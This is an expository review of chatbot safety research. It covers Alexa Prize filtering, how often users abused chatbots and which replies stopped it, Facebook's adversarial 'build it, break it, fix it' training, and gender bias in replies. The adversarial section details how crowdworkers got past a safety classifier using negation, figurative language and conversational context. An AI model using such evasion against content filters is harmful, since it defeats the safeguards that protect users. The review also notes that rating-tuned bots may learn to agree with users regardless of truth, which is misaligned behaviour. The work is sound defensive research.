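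Much of the team's safety work therefore went into making the filter less strict. CASPR exempted harmless phrases found in past conversations, including "share", "oh my god" and "Chinese food". It treated a recognized name as a single unit, so the filter no longer flagged "James Bond" for containing "bond". It also used a classifier to separate factual questions from open-ended ones, and let all the factual ones through.

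The first two changes fix plain mistakes like the one that made Zo dismiss a mention of a bar mitzvah. The third is riskier, because a question about a lethal dose is also factual. Even a good classifier would still have needed such fixes. If one message in 20 were sensitive, almost four in ten flags from Amazon's 2018 classifier would be wrong, given the hit and false-alarm rates from its test.

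### How often users were abusive

In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) ran a keyword search on 360,000 conversations that the Heriot-Watt team had collected during the Alexa Prize, and estimated that users sent sexually explicit messages in about 4% of them. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) found abuse, most of it sexual, in about 5% of 600,000 conversations. The New Statesman reported that the head of Robin Labs, a maker of voice assistants, also put the share of sexually explicit interactions at 5%.

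Other counts are higher. *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) reports some level of offensiveness in more than 10% of conversations with Stanford's socialbot. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite older figures of 11% and 30% for other chatbots.

These rates are not directly comparable, because some cover only sexual remarks and others any offence, and because people who seek out a chatbot on a website may differ from those who own a smart speaker. The keyword filter behind the 4% estimate also missed 22% of cases in a check on 1,000 conversations. A rate of 5–10% of conversations is a reasonable summary for the Alexa Prize, and it was high enough that every team needed a planned reply.

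The abuse also differed from the abuse most detectors were trained on. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had experts label real messages to a socialbot, a rule-based chatbot and a task assistant. The messages contained more sexual aggression towards the system's persona than other collections of abusive language did. Existing detectors had F1 scores below 90% on these messages.

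### What chatbots replied to harassment

In 2017 a journalist at Quartz sexually harassed Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Home to test their responses. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) reports that the assistants mostly evaded the remarks, sometimes thanked the user or flirted, and rarely objected. Two years later UNESCO criticized voice assistants for modelling "acceptance and tolerance of sexual harassment and verbal abuse", according to the New Statesman (2021). This criticism concerns what people learn from a system that has a woman's voice and tolerates abuse, and it does not depend on believing that the software suffers.

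Cercas Curry and Rieser extended the Quartz test in their 2018 study. They wrote 35 prompts that summarized real messages from the competition: questions about gender and sexuality, sexualized comments, insults and sexual demands. They put these to commercial assistants, rule-based chatbots, chatbots trained on conversations and, for comparison, chatbots designed for sexual talk. Of the 689 replies, 40.5% were nonsensical, a category that included silence, search results and "I don't know". Another 26.1% were negative in some way, and polite refusals made up only 5.9%. Flirtation accounted for 22%, largely because of the adult chatbots.

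Cercas Curry and Rieser also tested whether clean training data would help. They trained a small end-to-end model on 20,000 Reddit exchanges with the profanity filtered out, but it still seemed flirtatious. When they asked it a lewd question about its body, it replied "How about you ask me?" They concluded that biased data was not the cause and that people read a sexual meaning into a vague reply when it follows a sexual remark.

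The experiment supports the second half of this conclusion better than the first. Removing swear words does not remove flirting, so the filtered data may still have contained it. Either way, a profanity filter is not enough for developers, because it would let through both the training data and the reply.

### Which replies people found appropriate

In the 2019 study, the researchers tested which replies people considered appropriate. They increased the prompts to 109, collected 2,441 replies from the same kinds of systems and sorted them into 14 types. 472 crowdworkers then compared four replies at a time, with ungrammatical and incoherent ones left out. They judged the replies by what would be acceptable behaviour at work, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

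| Type of reply | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.480 |
| No answer | 0.445 |
| Joke that does not encourage the user | 0.429 |
| "I don't know" | 0.429 |
| Telling the user off | 0.423 |
| Changing the subject | 0.414 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.401 |
| Flirting | 0.344 |
| Insulting the user back | 0.341 |

Polite refusal came first for men and women and in every age group. The order in the middle of the table is much less certain, because individual ratings typically varied by almost 0.2 around these means and most of the replies there did not differ significantly from one another. Ratings of some replies also differed by age. Raters aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second, at 0.445, while those over 45 ranked them last, at 0.308. The researchers had demographic details for only 190 people, so these subgroups are small.

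The best reply also depended on what the user had said. Avoiding a direct answer scored highest after a sexual demand, at 0.483, but near the bottom after a question about gender or sexuality, at 0.376. Telling the user off scored best after an insult. Cercas Curry and Rieser inferred that a chatbot should adapt its reply to the user's age and the severity of the abuse.

Few systems often used the most popular reply, a polite refusal. Alley, a rule-based chatbot for people learning English, refused politely 31% of the time and received the highest rating. Among the commercial assistants, Cortana refused politely most often, at 17%, and Alexa least often, at 2%. The model trained on filtered Reddit data rated no better than two of the adult chatbots, and the researchers classed 44% of its replies as flirtation.

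These raters were all onlookers, whereas Chin and Yi studied the people doing the abusing, in an experiment published in 2019 and a larger one with Molefi in 2020. They told participants to abuse three chatbots in turn, by text or by voice. One chatbot avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. After each conversation the participants reported their guilt, anger and shame, because earlier research had linked guilt and shame to less aggression. They felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic chatbot, and judged it the most capable. They rated the avoiding chatbot the most inappropriate, although onlookers had given polite refusals their highest marks. Cercas Curry and Rieser objected that people who abuse a chatbot on instruction are not genuine abusers, so their feelings may be a poor guide to what would make a real abuser stop.

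### Which replies stopped the abuse

The developers of Stanford's socialbot tested four basic responses on users who had chosen to be abusive. The bot could avoid the topic ("I'd rather not talk about that"), ask why the user had said it, point out that the remark was inappropriate, or express sympathy with the user's wish to discuss it. In some versions it added the user's name or immediately proposed a new topic, such as favourite musicians. The developers measured the re-offence rate, the share of conversations in which the user made another offensive remark after the bot's first response.

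The team published its results in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* and in the 2021 study by Li and colleagues. For the later study, the team collected 13,276 offensive conversations between May and August 2020 and compared strategies across 11,474 of them.

| Response | Re-offence rate, 2020 paper | Re-offence rate, 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 55.4% | 91.8% |
| Avoid, with name | 39.1% | 93.8% |
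| Avoid, then new topic | 58.3% | 46.6% |
| Avoid, with name, then new topic | 34.6% | 40.6% |
| Ask why | 52.0% | 95.2% |
| Ask why, with name | 63.8% | 94.7% |
| Object, then new topic | 56.7% | 47.1% |
| Sympathize, then new topic | 46.1% | 43.2% |

In the first column, changing the topic made little difference, while using the user's name helped a great deal. In the second, changing the topic halved the re-offence rate, and using the name had no effect without a new topic. Different definitions of an offence may explain part of this difference. The 2020 paper used a general blocklist. For the later study, the researchers picked the 500 most common overtly offensive messages from a month of conversations and triggered the experiment only when a user said one of these or ended a sentence with it. This rule had a precision of 91.7% but a recall of 64.4%, and it may have selected more determined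 offenders. To count repeat offences, they used a much broader rule, which caught every offence in their check, but 17% of its flags were wrong.

Another reason to doubt the effect of using a user's name is that the bot could do so only if the user had volunteered it, and people who introduce themselves to a chatbot may be more cooperative to begin with.

Other results hold in both columns. Avoiding the remark, using the name and proposing a new topic together gave the lowest rate. Sympathy did better than plain avoidance when both led to a new topic, although the 3.4-point difference in the 2021 data did not pass the researchers' stricter significance test. Objecting to the remark was not clearly better or worse than avoiding it.

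Re-offence rates can mislead because a user who ends the conversation cannot offend again, so Li and colleagues also counted turns. When the bot avoided the remark without proposing a new topic, the few users who did not re-offend left after about one more turn, so their abuse stopped only because the conversation ended. When the bot also used the user's name and proposed a new topic, users who did not re-offend stayed for 16 more turns on average, and those who re-offended took nearly nine turns to do so.

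### Why the measures disagree

Onlookers had found polite refusals, such as "I'd rather not talk about that", the most appropriate type of reply. In the 2021 experiment, however, 92% of the users who received that reply on its own offended again, almost always in their next message. The onlookers were judging whether the reply was fitting, but the re-offence rate depends on what the user can do next, and a refusal alone leaves the offensive remark as the only topic.

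Star ratings were a third standard, and they decided who advanced in the competition. Cercas Curry and Rieser warned that a system tuned to customer satisfaction may learn to agree with the user regardless of what is true or right. Playing along with an abusive user could therefore earn the best rating.

When Stanford's bot discussed harmless subjects such as food, users were as willing to keep sharing opinions if it listened to their reasons and then disagreed as if it always agreed with them. In both cases, 58.7% wanted to continue, compared with 52.7% if the bot disagreed and then gave in. Nobody ran this comparison on offensive opinions.

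Ratings are also a poor way to compare answers to abuse. Offensive users gave Stanford's bot lower ratings, but users who are having a bad conversation may turn abusive, and some hostile users give low marks whatever the bot says. Mood also affects ratings. Tartan asked its users how they were, and Larionov and colleagues found that those in a great mood rated the conversation over 1.4 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who were unhappy.

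The need to keep customers satisfied also limited which replies researchers could test. The competition's rules prevented Li and colleagues from trying jokes or a withdrawal of affection, a technique borrowed from parenting. CASPR, however, answered several offensive messages in a row with one of 272 clean jokes for children. Going by the 2019 ratings, these jokes would have amused younger adults but annoyed those over 45.

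A reply that lowers the re-offence rate can still be a bad reply. Li and colleagues warned that a female-voiced assistant that cheerfully changes the subject may suggest to users that abuse has no consequences. Dinan and colleagues raised a similar doubt about judging replies by re-offence rates. Facebook nevertheless made changing the subject the standard response of its safer BlenderBot models in 2020. Later work has not settled the matter. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) tests language models with invented abusive prompts instead of real users, so it can assess the replies but not whether they stop users from being abusive.

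Stanford's figures suggest that a chatbot can object to abuse with little or no increase in repeat offences, provided that it then proposes another topic. In the 2021 experiment, users re-offended in 47.1% of conversations when the bot called the remark inappropriate before changing the subject, and in 46.6% when it only declined to discuss the remark.

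## Build it, break it, fix it: training a detector against human attack, 2019

The Alexa Prize's safety classifiers learned from messages written mostly by people who had no filter to evade. Tay's users had shown that strangers will search for a chatbot's weak points, and a classifier that catches ordinary insults may miss one written to get past it. In August 2019, Dinan and colleagues at Facebook published a method called "build it, break it, fix it". They had crowdworkers attack a classifier, retrained it on the successful attacks, and then had the workers attack the new version.

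### From secure software to language

The name comes from a contest in writing secure programs, which Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) describe in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*. Teams had about two weeks to write a program to a specification, such as a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages an eavesdropper can't read or alter. They then spent two weeks trying to break one another's programs. They had to prove each flaw with a test case, and a security flaw earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. Finally, the builders fixed the flaws the breakers had found. In 2015, 116 teams took part.

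Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) adapted the contest to language in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*. In one of their two tasks, builders wrote programs that judged whether a film review was positive. Breakers slightly changed a real sentence, hoping a program would get one version right and the other wrong. A simple program might correctly label "I love this movie!" as positive but label "I'm mad for this movie!" as negative. Ettinger and colleagues expected users to attack any released language program for fun, but their contest had no fixing phase. Dinan and colleagues restored that phase, replaced the expert teams with crowdworkers and repeated the cycle.

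### The procedure

1. **Build.** The researchers trained a BERT classifier, A₀, on the Wikipedia comments.
2. **Break.** Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that A₀ labelled as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these.
3. **Fix.** The researchers trained a new classifier, A₁, on the Wikipedia comments and the new messages together.
4. **Repeat.** Workers attacked the new classifier, and the researchers added the next 1,000 messages to the training data.

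From the second round on, a message had to get past both A₀ and the newest classifier. Three rounds produced 3,000 offensive messages and a final classifier, A₃.

The workers could earn up to five points per game, with two attempts at each point so that they could learn about the classifier from a failed attempt. The points had no monetary value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort. Half of the time, the workers also received a topic, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to keep the messages varied.

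The workers wrote only offensive messages, so the researchers took safe ones from ConvAI2, a set of polite getting-to-know-you conversations that Facebook later used to train BlenderBot, and had two workers check each one. They used nine safe messages for every offensive one, roughly the ratio in the Wikipedia data. They set aside most of each round for training and some for tuning, which left 100 offensive messages in each round's test set.

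A classifier might improve simply because it has more data. To separate this effect from the effect of the attacks, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, mixed them with safe messages in the same way, and trained a comparison model on them.

### How the attacks changed

The attacks soon became harder. The second column below shows the workers' average score, and the others show the share of attempted messages that got past the classifiers.

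| Round | Average score out of 5 | Passed every classifier in use | Passed A₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 31.1% | 75.8% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 18.3% | 83.2% |

The workers' scores fell because the newer classifiers caught more, not because the workers had become tired or careless. The last column shows that they were at least as good at fooling the original classifier in the third round as in the first.

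To find out what kind of language got past the detector, annotators compared 100 ordinary offensive messages with 100 from the first round of attacks, without knowing which were which.

| Property of the message | Ordinary | First-round attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
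| Requires knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

With samples this small, the difference in sarcasm could be due to chance, but an automatic count over all the messages confirms the changes in profanity and negation. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary messages, 2.6% of the first-round attacks and 1.2% of the third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8%, 5.8% and 9.8% of the same three groups.

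The classifier A₀ already recognized swearing, so the workers had to find other ways to offend. One wrote about snakes hiding in the grass, using no offensive words. Other messages were about eating cats, which a classifier can recognize as offensive only if it has learned that many cultures find the idea repellent. Bullying fell from 60% of the ordinary sample to 28% of the attacks, while messages aimed at a protected group, such as a religion or ethnicity, rose from 16% to 25%.

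### What the retrained classifiers caught

The table gives the unsafe F1 of each classifier on each test. The last column shows the comparison model, which was trained on the same number of messages as A₃.

| Test | A₀ | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ | Ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
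| Attacks, round 1 | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Attacks, round 2 | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Attacks, round 3 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Attacks, all rounds | 0 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 | 41.8 |

The zeros arise because the researchers kept an attack only if it had fooled both A₀ and the newest classifier at the time, so those classifiers were certain to miss every offensive message in that round. A₀ had flagged 25.7% of what the workers tried in the first round, but the researchers left those messages out of the data. The improvement from 0 to 67.6 therefore greatly exaggerates what the method achieved.

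The comparison between 67.6 and 41.8 is much fairer, because nobody selected the attacks for fooling either model. A₃ caught 65% of the offensive messages in the three rounds of attacks, and the comparison model caught 29%. Ordinary data helped against the first round but was almost useless against the third, where the comparison model caught only 8%.

A₃ still missed half of the third-round attacks. The workers had also aimed those attacks at A₂. People attacked A₃ itself only in a different task, where they had a conversation to build on, so the experiment doesn't show how A₃ would have performed in another round of the same game.

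Retraining also seems to have made the classifiers miss some messages that earlier versions could catch. A₁ caught 22 of the 100 third-round test messages, all of which A₂ had missed, even though A₂ had been trained on all of A₁'s data and more.

### The cost in false alarms

A₃ was worse than A₀ on the Wikipedia comments. Its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. The number of false alarms follows from these two figures:

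$$FP = TP\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

Suppose a website receives 1,000 messages, of which 100 are offensive. A₀ catches about 82 of them and raises 14 false alarms. A₃ catches about 86 and raises 35. Switching from A₀ to A₃ catches four or five more offensive messages but wrongly flags about 20 more harmless ones.

When abuse is rarer, a smaller share of flags is correct. If only one message in 100 were offensive and each detector kept its hit and false-alarm rates, about a third of A₀'s flags would be correct, compared with less than a fifth of A₃'s.

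The extra data alone did not cause this, since the comparison model would catch 82 offensive messages and raise 18 false alarms on the same 1,000 messages. A more likely cause is that the attackers wrote offensive messages that looked harmless, but nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat negation or figures of speech in general as signs of offense. The safe half of the data is small talk between strangers, which provides few counterexamples.

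### Offence that depends on the conversation

In a further round, the researchers showed workers part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked them to continue it with an offensive reply that both A₀ and A₃ would classify as safe. In one conversation, somebody mentioned working at a gas station. The worker replied that the person needed to follow their dream of not working in one, a sentence that is harmless by itself but unkind as an answer.

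Attacks became easier again. The average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89 and the messages became shorter, because workers could rely on the conversation for part of the insult. The size of the change is uncertain, because the paper also reports that 76.8% of these messages got past both classifiers, which would imply an average score of about 4.7 with two attempts per point. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the published scores for the three earlier rounds. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, but either figure means that A₃ was easier to fool in a conversation than A₂ had been with single messages.

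The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies, mixed them with safe ones at the same ratio, and trained classifiers with and without the preceding conversation. They ran each version five times and averaged the F1 scores for the unsafe class.

| Classifier | Reply only | Reply and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (fastText) | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT with segments marked | 59.0 | 66.4 |

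fastText classifies a text from the average of its word vectors, so it can't use word order or who wrote each word. If an offensive eight-word reply follows 40 harmless words of conversation, the reply makes up only a sixth of the average, and the harmless words outweigh it.

BERT processes words in relation to one another, so it can use the conversation to interpret the reply. The version with segments also adds one learned vector to every word of the conversation and a different one to every word of the reply. These vectors mark which words the network has to judge, and adding them doubled the benefit of context from 3.7 points to 7.4.

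BERT still reached 59.0 when given only the reply, so it often didn't need the conversation to recognize an attack. Some of that score may not reflect an understanding of offence. Workers playing a game wrote the offensive replies, while the safe ones came from ordinary small talk, so a classifier could do fairly well by telling the two styles apart.

Context also matters less when nobody is trying to exploit it. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had two groups of people judge the same 250 Wikipedia comments, and showed only one group the discussion title and the preceding comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine seemed toxic only in context and four only without it. The researchers then trained several classifiers on larger sets of comments and found no evidence that context improved them. The gain of 7.4 points therefore applies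 when people deliberately use the conversation to attack, which is a reasonable assumption for a public chatbot but not for most online discussion.

### What the data left out

The dataset was small for the number of questions the researchers used it to answer. With 100 offensive messages in a test, a recall of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The gap between A₃ and the comparison model is far too large to be chance, but the slight drops from A₂ to A₃ on the first two rounds of attacks could be noise.

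Dinan and colleagues acknowledged that the labels were binary, so the jibe about the gas station counted the same as a threat of violence. Binary labels are enough for a filter that only blocks messages, but they don't help a chatbot choose an answer. The Alexa Prize research had found that the best answer to an insult differs from the best answer to a sexual demand.

People had also written every message in the data. In 2020, Xu and colleagues at the same company pointed out that the classifier had no examples of conversations between a person and a chatbot. A chatbot makes mistakes that an attacker typing insults does not, such as politely agreeing with something hateful. In their next experiments, the researchers had people attack the chatbot itself.

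### Whether the gains last

The closest successor, *Learning from the Worst* (2020), concerned hate speech. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues trained 20 annotators and collected 41,255 entries in four rounds. The annotators tricked the classifier with both hateful entries that looked harmless and harmless ones that looked hateful. From the second round on, they also edited entries just enough to reverse the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from an ethnic group to the local council.

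This seems to have solved the problem of false alarms, though not at once. On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test messages, the classifier trained after one round recognized 91% of the hateful messages but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than its predecessor. The final classifier recognized 95% of the hateful messages and 93% of the harmless ones. However, the annotators had worked from a list of known weaknesses similar to those that HateCheck tests, so the test was not fully independent. Progress against the annotators also levelled off after the third round. The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second and 27.8% in the third, and was 27.7% in the fourth.

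A more independent test, however, found that three further rounds of attacks had not made the classifiers better at judging real posts. In *Hatevolution* (2025), Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues ran the classifiers from all four rounds on Reddit posts written between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first-round classifier had an average F1 score across hateful and harmless posts of 0.598, and the later ones scored 0.553, 0.564 and 0.592. The later classifiers also changed their verdict more often than the first when the researchers replaced a word in a sentence with a newly coined synonym.

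Experiments on other language tasks found a similar pattern. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia passages, randomly assigning some of them to try to fool a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied collection of 12 other question sets.

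More rounds may help, within limits. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of a task where a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds. By the end, the model trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data on an expert-written test about the same ten passages. It had no advantage on outside test sets, and each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

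Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) explained in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* why progress can stall. Suppose that each newly trained classifier still gets a small share ε of its training distribution wrong, and that three successive classifiers vote. The vote fails only if two of them err on the same message. Each later classifier has trained on its predecessors' mistakes, so it repeats only a fraction of them, roughly in proportion to ε. If the starting data resemble the messages that matter, then

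$$\text{error of the vote} \le O(\varepsilon^2)$$

They proved that progress beyond three rounds is not guaranteed in general, because an imperfect classifier can get examples wrong that an earlier one got right. Disputed labels make this worse, since the process concentrates on mislabelled examples. This is a serious problem for offensive language, because judges often disagree about it. Dinan and colleagues also used only their newest classifier rather than a vote among classifiers, so the guarantee for three rounds does not cover their method.

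A safety classifier trained partly on the 2019 attacks did worse on conversations with the public. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that its unsafe F1 was 86.2 on the test set from those attacks but 51.4 on conversations that people had held with BlenderBot 3. Selection partly explains the 51.4, as it does the zeros in 2019, because the classifier was already screening the chatbot's replies and the unsafe ones that remained were those it had missed. After the researchers added labelled BlenderBot 3 conversations to the training data, the score on such conversations rose to 98.4, but the score on the 2019 attacks fell to 78.7, a fall that selection does not explain.

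## Gender and demographic bias in chatbot replies, 2019–2021

The detectors of 2019 checked one message at a time, so they could miss demographic bias, which often appears only when someone compares replies. A chatbot that talks about fashion with people called Danielle and about finance with people called Josh treats the two groups differently, even if every reply is polite. Researchers therefore varied the gender, race or dialect in a prompt, kept the rest the same, and compared large numbers of replies.

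### Paired prompts

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019), in *Does Gender Matter?*, made pairs of messages by swapping words in Twitter messages. In the gender test, "he" became "she" and "husband" became "wife". In the race test, they replaced standard English words with words from a list of African American English, so "this" became "dis". They gave 300,000 pairs of each kind to an end-to-end model and to a retrieval system with 500,000 candidate replies, both trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges.

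They called a chatbot *D* fair to groups *A* and *B* on a measure *M* if its replies have the same average score for both:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[M(D(C_A))]=\mathbb{E}\,[M(D(C_B))]$$

Here *C*_A is a message that refers to group *A*, and *C*_B is the same message with those references changed to group *B*. For politeness, the researchers counted the replies that Facebook's 2019 safety classifier flagged as offensive. For sentiment, they counted the replies that an automatic tool scored as strongly positive or negative. Because repetitive replies are dull, they also measured diversity, the number of different words and two-word sequences as a share of all the words in the replies.

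| Chatbot and prompts | Offensive | Positive | Negative | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, male words | 36.8% | 2.6% | 0.71% | 0.19% |
| End-to-end, female words | 40.1% | 2.5% | 1.15% | 0.19% |
| End-to-end, standard English | 26.1% | 2.5% | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| End-to-end, African American English | 27.1% | 2.1% | 0.47% | 0.22% |
| Retrieval, male words | 21.1% | 11.7% | 1.86% | 3.18% |
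| Retrieval, female words | 23.8% | 10.9% | 1.96% | 2.42% |
| Retrieval, standard English | 12.4% | 10.7% | 1.38% | 4.93% |
| Retrieval, African American English | 16.4% | 9.7% | 1.54% | 4.30% |

Both chatbots did worse on prompts with female words or African American English. The end-to-end model also used 62.5% more family words, such as "wedding", when the prompt contained female words. With 300,000 pairs, even a trivial difference, such as 2.6% versus 2.5% positive replies, is statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance.

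The race test is the weaker of the two because swapping in a few words, such as "wazzup" and "supafly", is a crude way to imitate a dialect. The words swapped in the gender test mostly described the person under discussion, so the test showed how the chatbots talked about women but gave little evidence of how they talked to them. The researchers' summary, that females received more offensive replies, is broader than what the test measured.

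### Changing the data or the training

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the end-to-end model. Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training exchange that contains a listed word and swaps the word in the copy. This increased the training data from 2.6 million exchanges to 4.2 million. The other remedy, word embedding regularization, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=L_{\text{ori}}+k\sum_{(w,\,w')}\lVert e_w-e_{w'}\rVert_2$$

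The penalty grows with the distance between the vectors of two paired words, such as "he" and "she". The researchers set its weight, *k*, to 0.5.

Augmentation reduced the gender gap in offensive replies from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5, but the relative gap in positive replies grew from 3.4% to 10.1%. The penalty eliminated the gender gaps, with 22.98% of replies flagged for both sexes, largely by making the model give similar replies to both versions of a message. For the retrieval system, Liu and colleagues suggested deleting biased candidates. That would remove insults, but it would not stop the system from choosing a harmless sentence, such as one about weddings, more often for women.

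A year later the same group tried to keep reasonable differences and remove only the unfair ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, counted "actress" as a legitimate sign of gender and "jealous", in a reply about a woman, as a biased one. Their method works in three steps:

1. They collected sentences with gendered words and removed any that were offensive, strongly emotional, or about careers or family.
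2. On the remaining sentences, they trained a network to split its representation of a sentence into two parts, so that the sentence's gender was easy to guess from the first part and hard to guess from the second.
3. They trained the chatbot against two small networks that guessed the gender of its replies, one from each part. The chatbot did well if the first guessed correctly and the second could not.

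If a chatbot calls only women jealous, the second network can use that word to infer gender, so training penalizes the pattern. The table shows the share of replies that were offensive, for messages with male words and for messages with female words.

| Model | Twitter, male | Twitter, female | Reddit films, male | Reddit films, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 22.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
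| Augmentation | 30.8% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Word vector penalty | 24.1% | 24.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial training | 12.8% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 17.8% |

On the Reddit data, the penalty made the chatbot offensive to both sexes equally often, almost half the time. Adversarial training left differences between the sexes small enough to be due to chance and produced more varied replies than the original model. But the researchers used the same measures to clean the training sentences and to test the chatbot, so the test could not reveal other kinds of bias. In one example of what the measures missed, a message said that a poor boy was sick. The original model replied that it was sorry to hear it, while the adversarially trained one replied that he was a very handsome man.

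### Gendered words in a fantasy game

Facebook's researchers first looked for gender bias in the training data. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) counted gendered words such as "king" and "she" in six collections of conversations. Male words made up 50% of the gendered words in ConvAI2, 70% on Reddit and 73% in LIGHT, a fantasy game in which crowdworkers write characters and then play them. LIGHT had 258 male characters and 159 female ones, and its character descriptions mentioned men almost three times as often as women.

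Few of the character descriptions in LIGHT were openly offensive. At least one of three annotators objected to just over 2% of them, but nobody flagged the description of farmer Bob's wife, in which she only looks after the animals and helps Bob. A chatbot trained on LIGHT exaggerated the gender imbalance. Even when all the gendered words in the human reply were female, about 78% of those in the chatbot's replies were male.

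Besides counterfactual augmentation, the researchers tried two other remedies, one of which was to collect better data. Crowdworkers, told to avoid stereotypes, rewrote existing characters as the opposite sex and invented new ones. They still invented three times as many men as women, so the researchers discarded the new male characters. Workers then used the balanced cast to write 507 conversations, about 6% of the size of the original data.

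The other remedy was a control token, a label that developers attach to training examples and then fix in use to steer a property of the reply. The researchers sorted replies into four bins, where F stands for female words, M for male words, ⁺ for at least one and ⁰ for none. Suppose a character asks who lives in the castle:

| Reply | Bin | Share of LIGHT test replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Only ghosts." | F⁰M⁰ | 60.65% |
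| "The king." | F⁰M⁺ | 27.21% |
| "The queen." | F⁺M⁰ | 7.61% |
| "The king and queen." | F⁺M⁺ | 4.63% |

In training, the model receives a question followed by the label F⁺M⁰ and learns to answer "The queen." After many such examples, it associates the label with female words. The developer can then add F⁰M⁰ to every conversation to get replies with few gendered words, or F⁺M⁰ to get replies with more female words.

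The model that combined all three remedies came closest to the gender balance of human replies. A safety classifier flagged 10.4% of its replies, compared with 14.3% of the original model's and 13.0% of the human replies in the test data. With the label fixed at F⁰M⁰, judges found it harder to guess the speaker's gender and considered the conversations just as engaging.

Counting words is a narrow measure of bias, however. The lists left out "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. If a woman says she spends her days cooking and cleaning, her reply is classed as F⁰M⁰ because it contains no listed gendered words. Liu and colleagues also objected that such counts do not separate bias from reasonable differences between the sexes.

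### The gender token on BST 2.7B

In 2020, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BST 2.7B with the same four labels and fixed the label at F⁰M⁰. They tested it on ordinary prompts and on 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot. Human judges decided whether each reply in the provoked conversations was acceptable, and the OK rate is the share they accepted.

| Measure | BST 2.7B | With F⁰M⁰ |
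|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies, Reddit prompts | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Flagged replies, ConvAI2 prompts | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Male words, Reddit prompts | 10.4% | 4.4% |
| Female words, Reddit prompts | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| OK rate, provoked conversations | 55.0% | 55.6% |

The flagged share on Reddit prompts fell by almost half, but the OK rate rose by only 0.6 points, or one reply out of 180. Xu and colleagues suggested that provoked conversations were the wrong test because the method addresses other problems. A chatbot can fail that test without using a gendered word. For example, when a user wrote that women belong in the home, the original BST 2.7B answered "They sure do", which counts as F⁰M⁰ because it contains no gendered words.

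The absence of gendered words alone does not explain the fall on Reddit prompts. When the researchers blocked a list of gendered words as the model wrote its replies, the flagged share fell only to 9.4%. The token probably shifts the model towards a different kind of reply, perhaps one that comments less on other people. Judges were equally happy to talk to either version, so Xu and colleagues still recommended the token, but conceded that its effect on bias needed other tests.

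### Bias about, to and from a speaker

A list of gendered words mainly captures how people talk about men and women. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) separated this from bias in how people address a man or a woman, and in how they speak as a man or a woman. A developer might want a chatbot to speak as a recognizably female character but address everyone in the same way.

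"Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification" (2020) describes a classifier, trained on eight existing datasets, that predicts the gender of the person discussed, the person addressed and the speaker. On sentences that crowdworkers had rewritten to make the gender clear, it was right 63% of the time about the person discussed, 78% about the person addressed and 72% about the speaker, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained only on the person discussed was right 44% of the time about the person addressed, so the language associated with gender differs between the dimensions.

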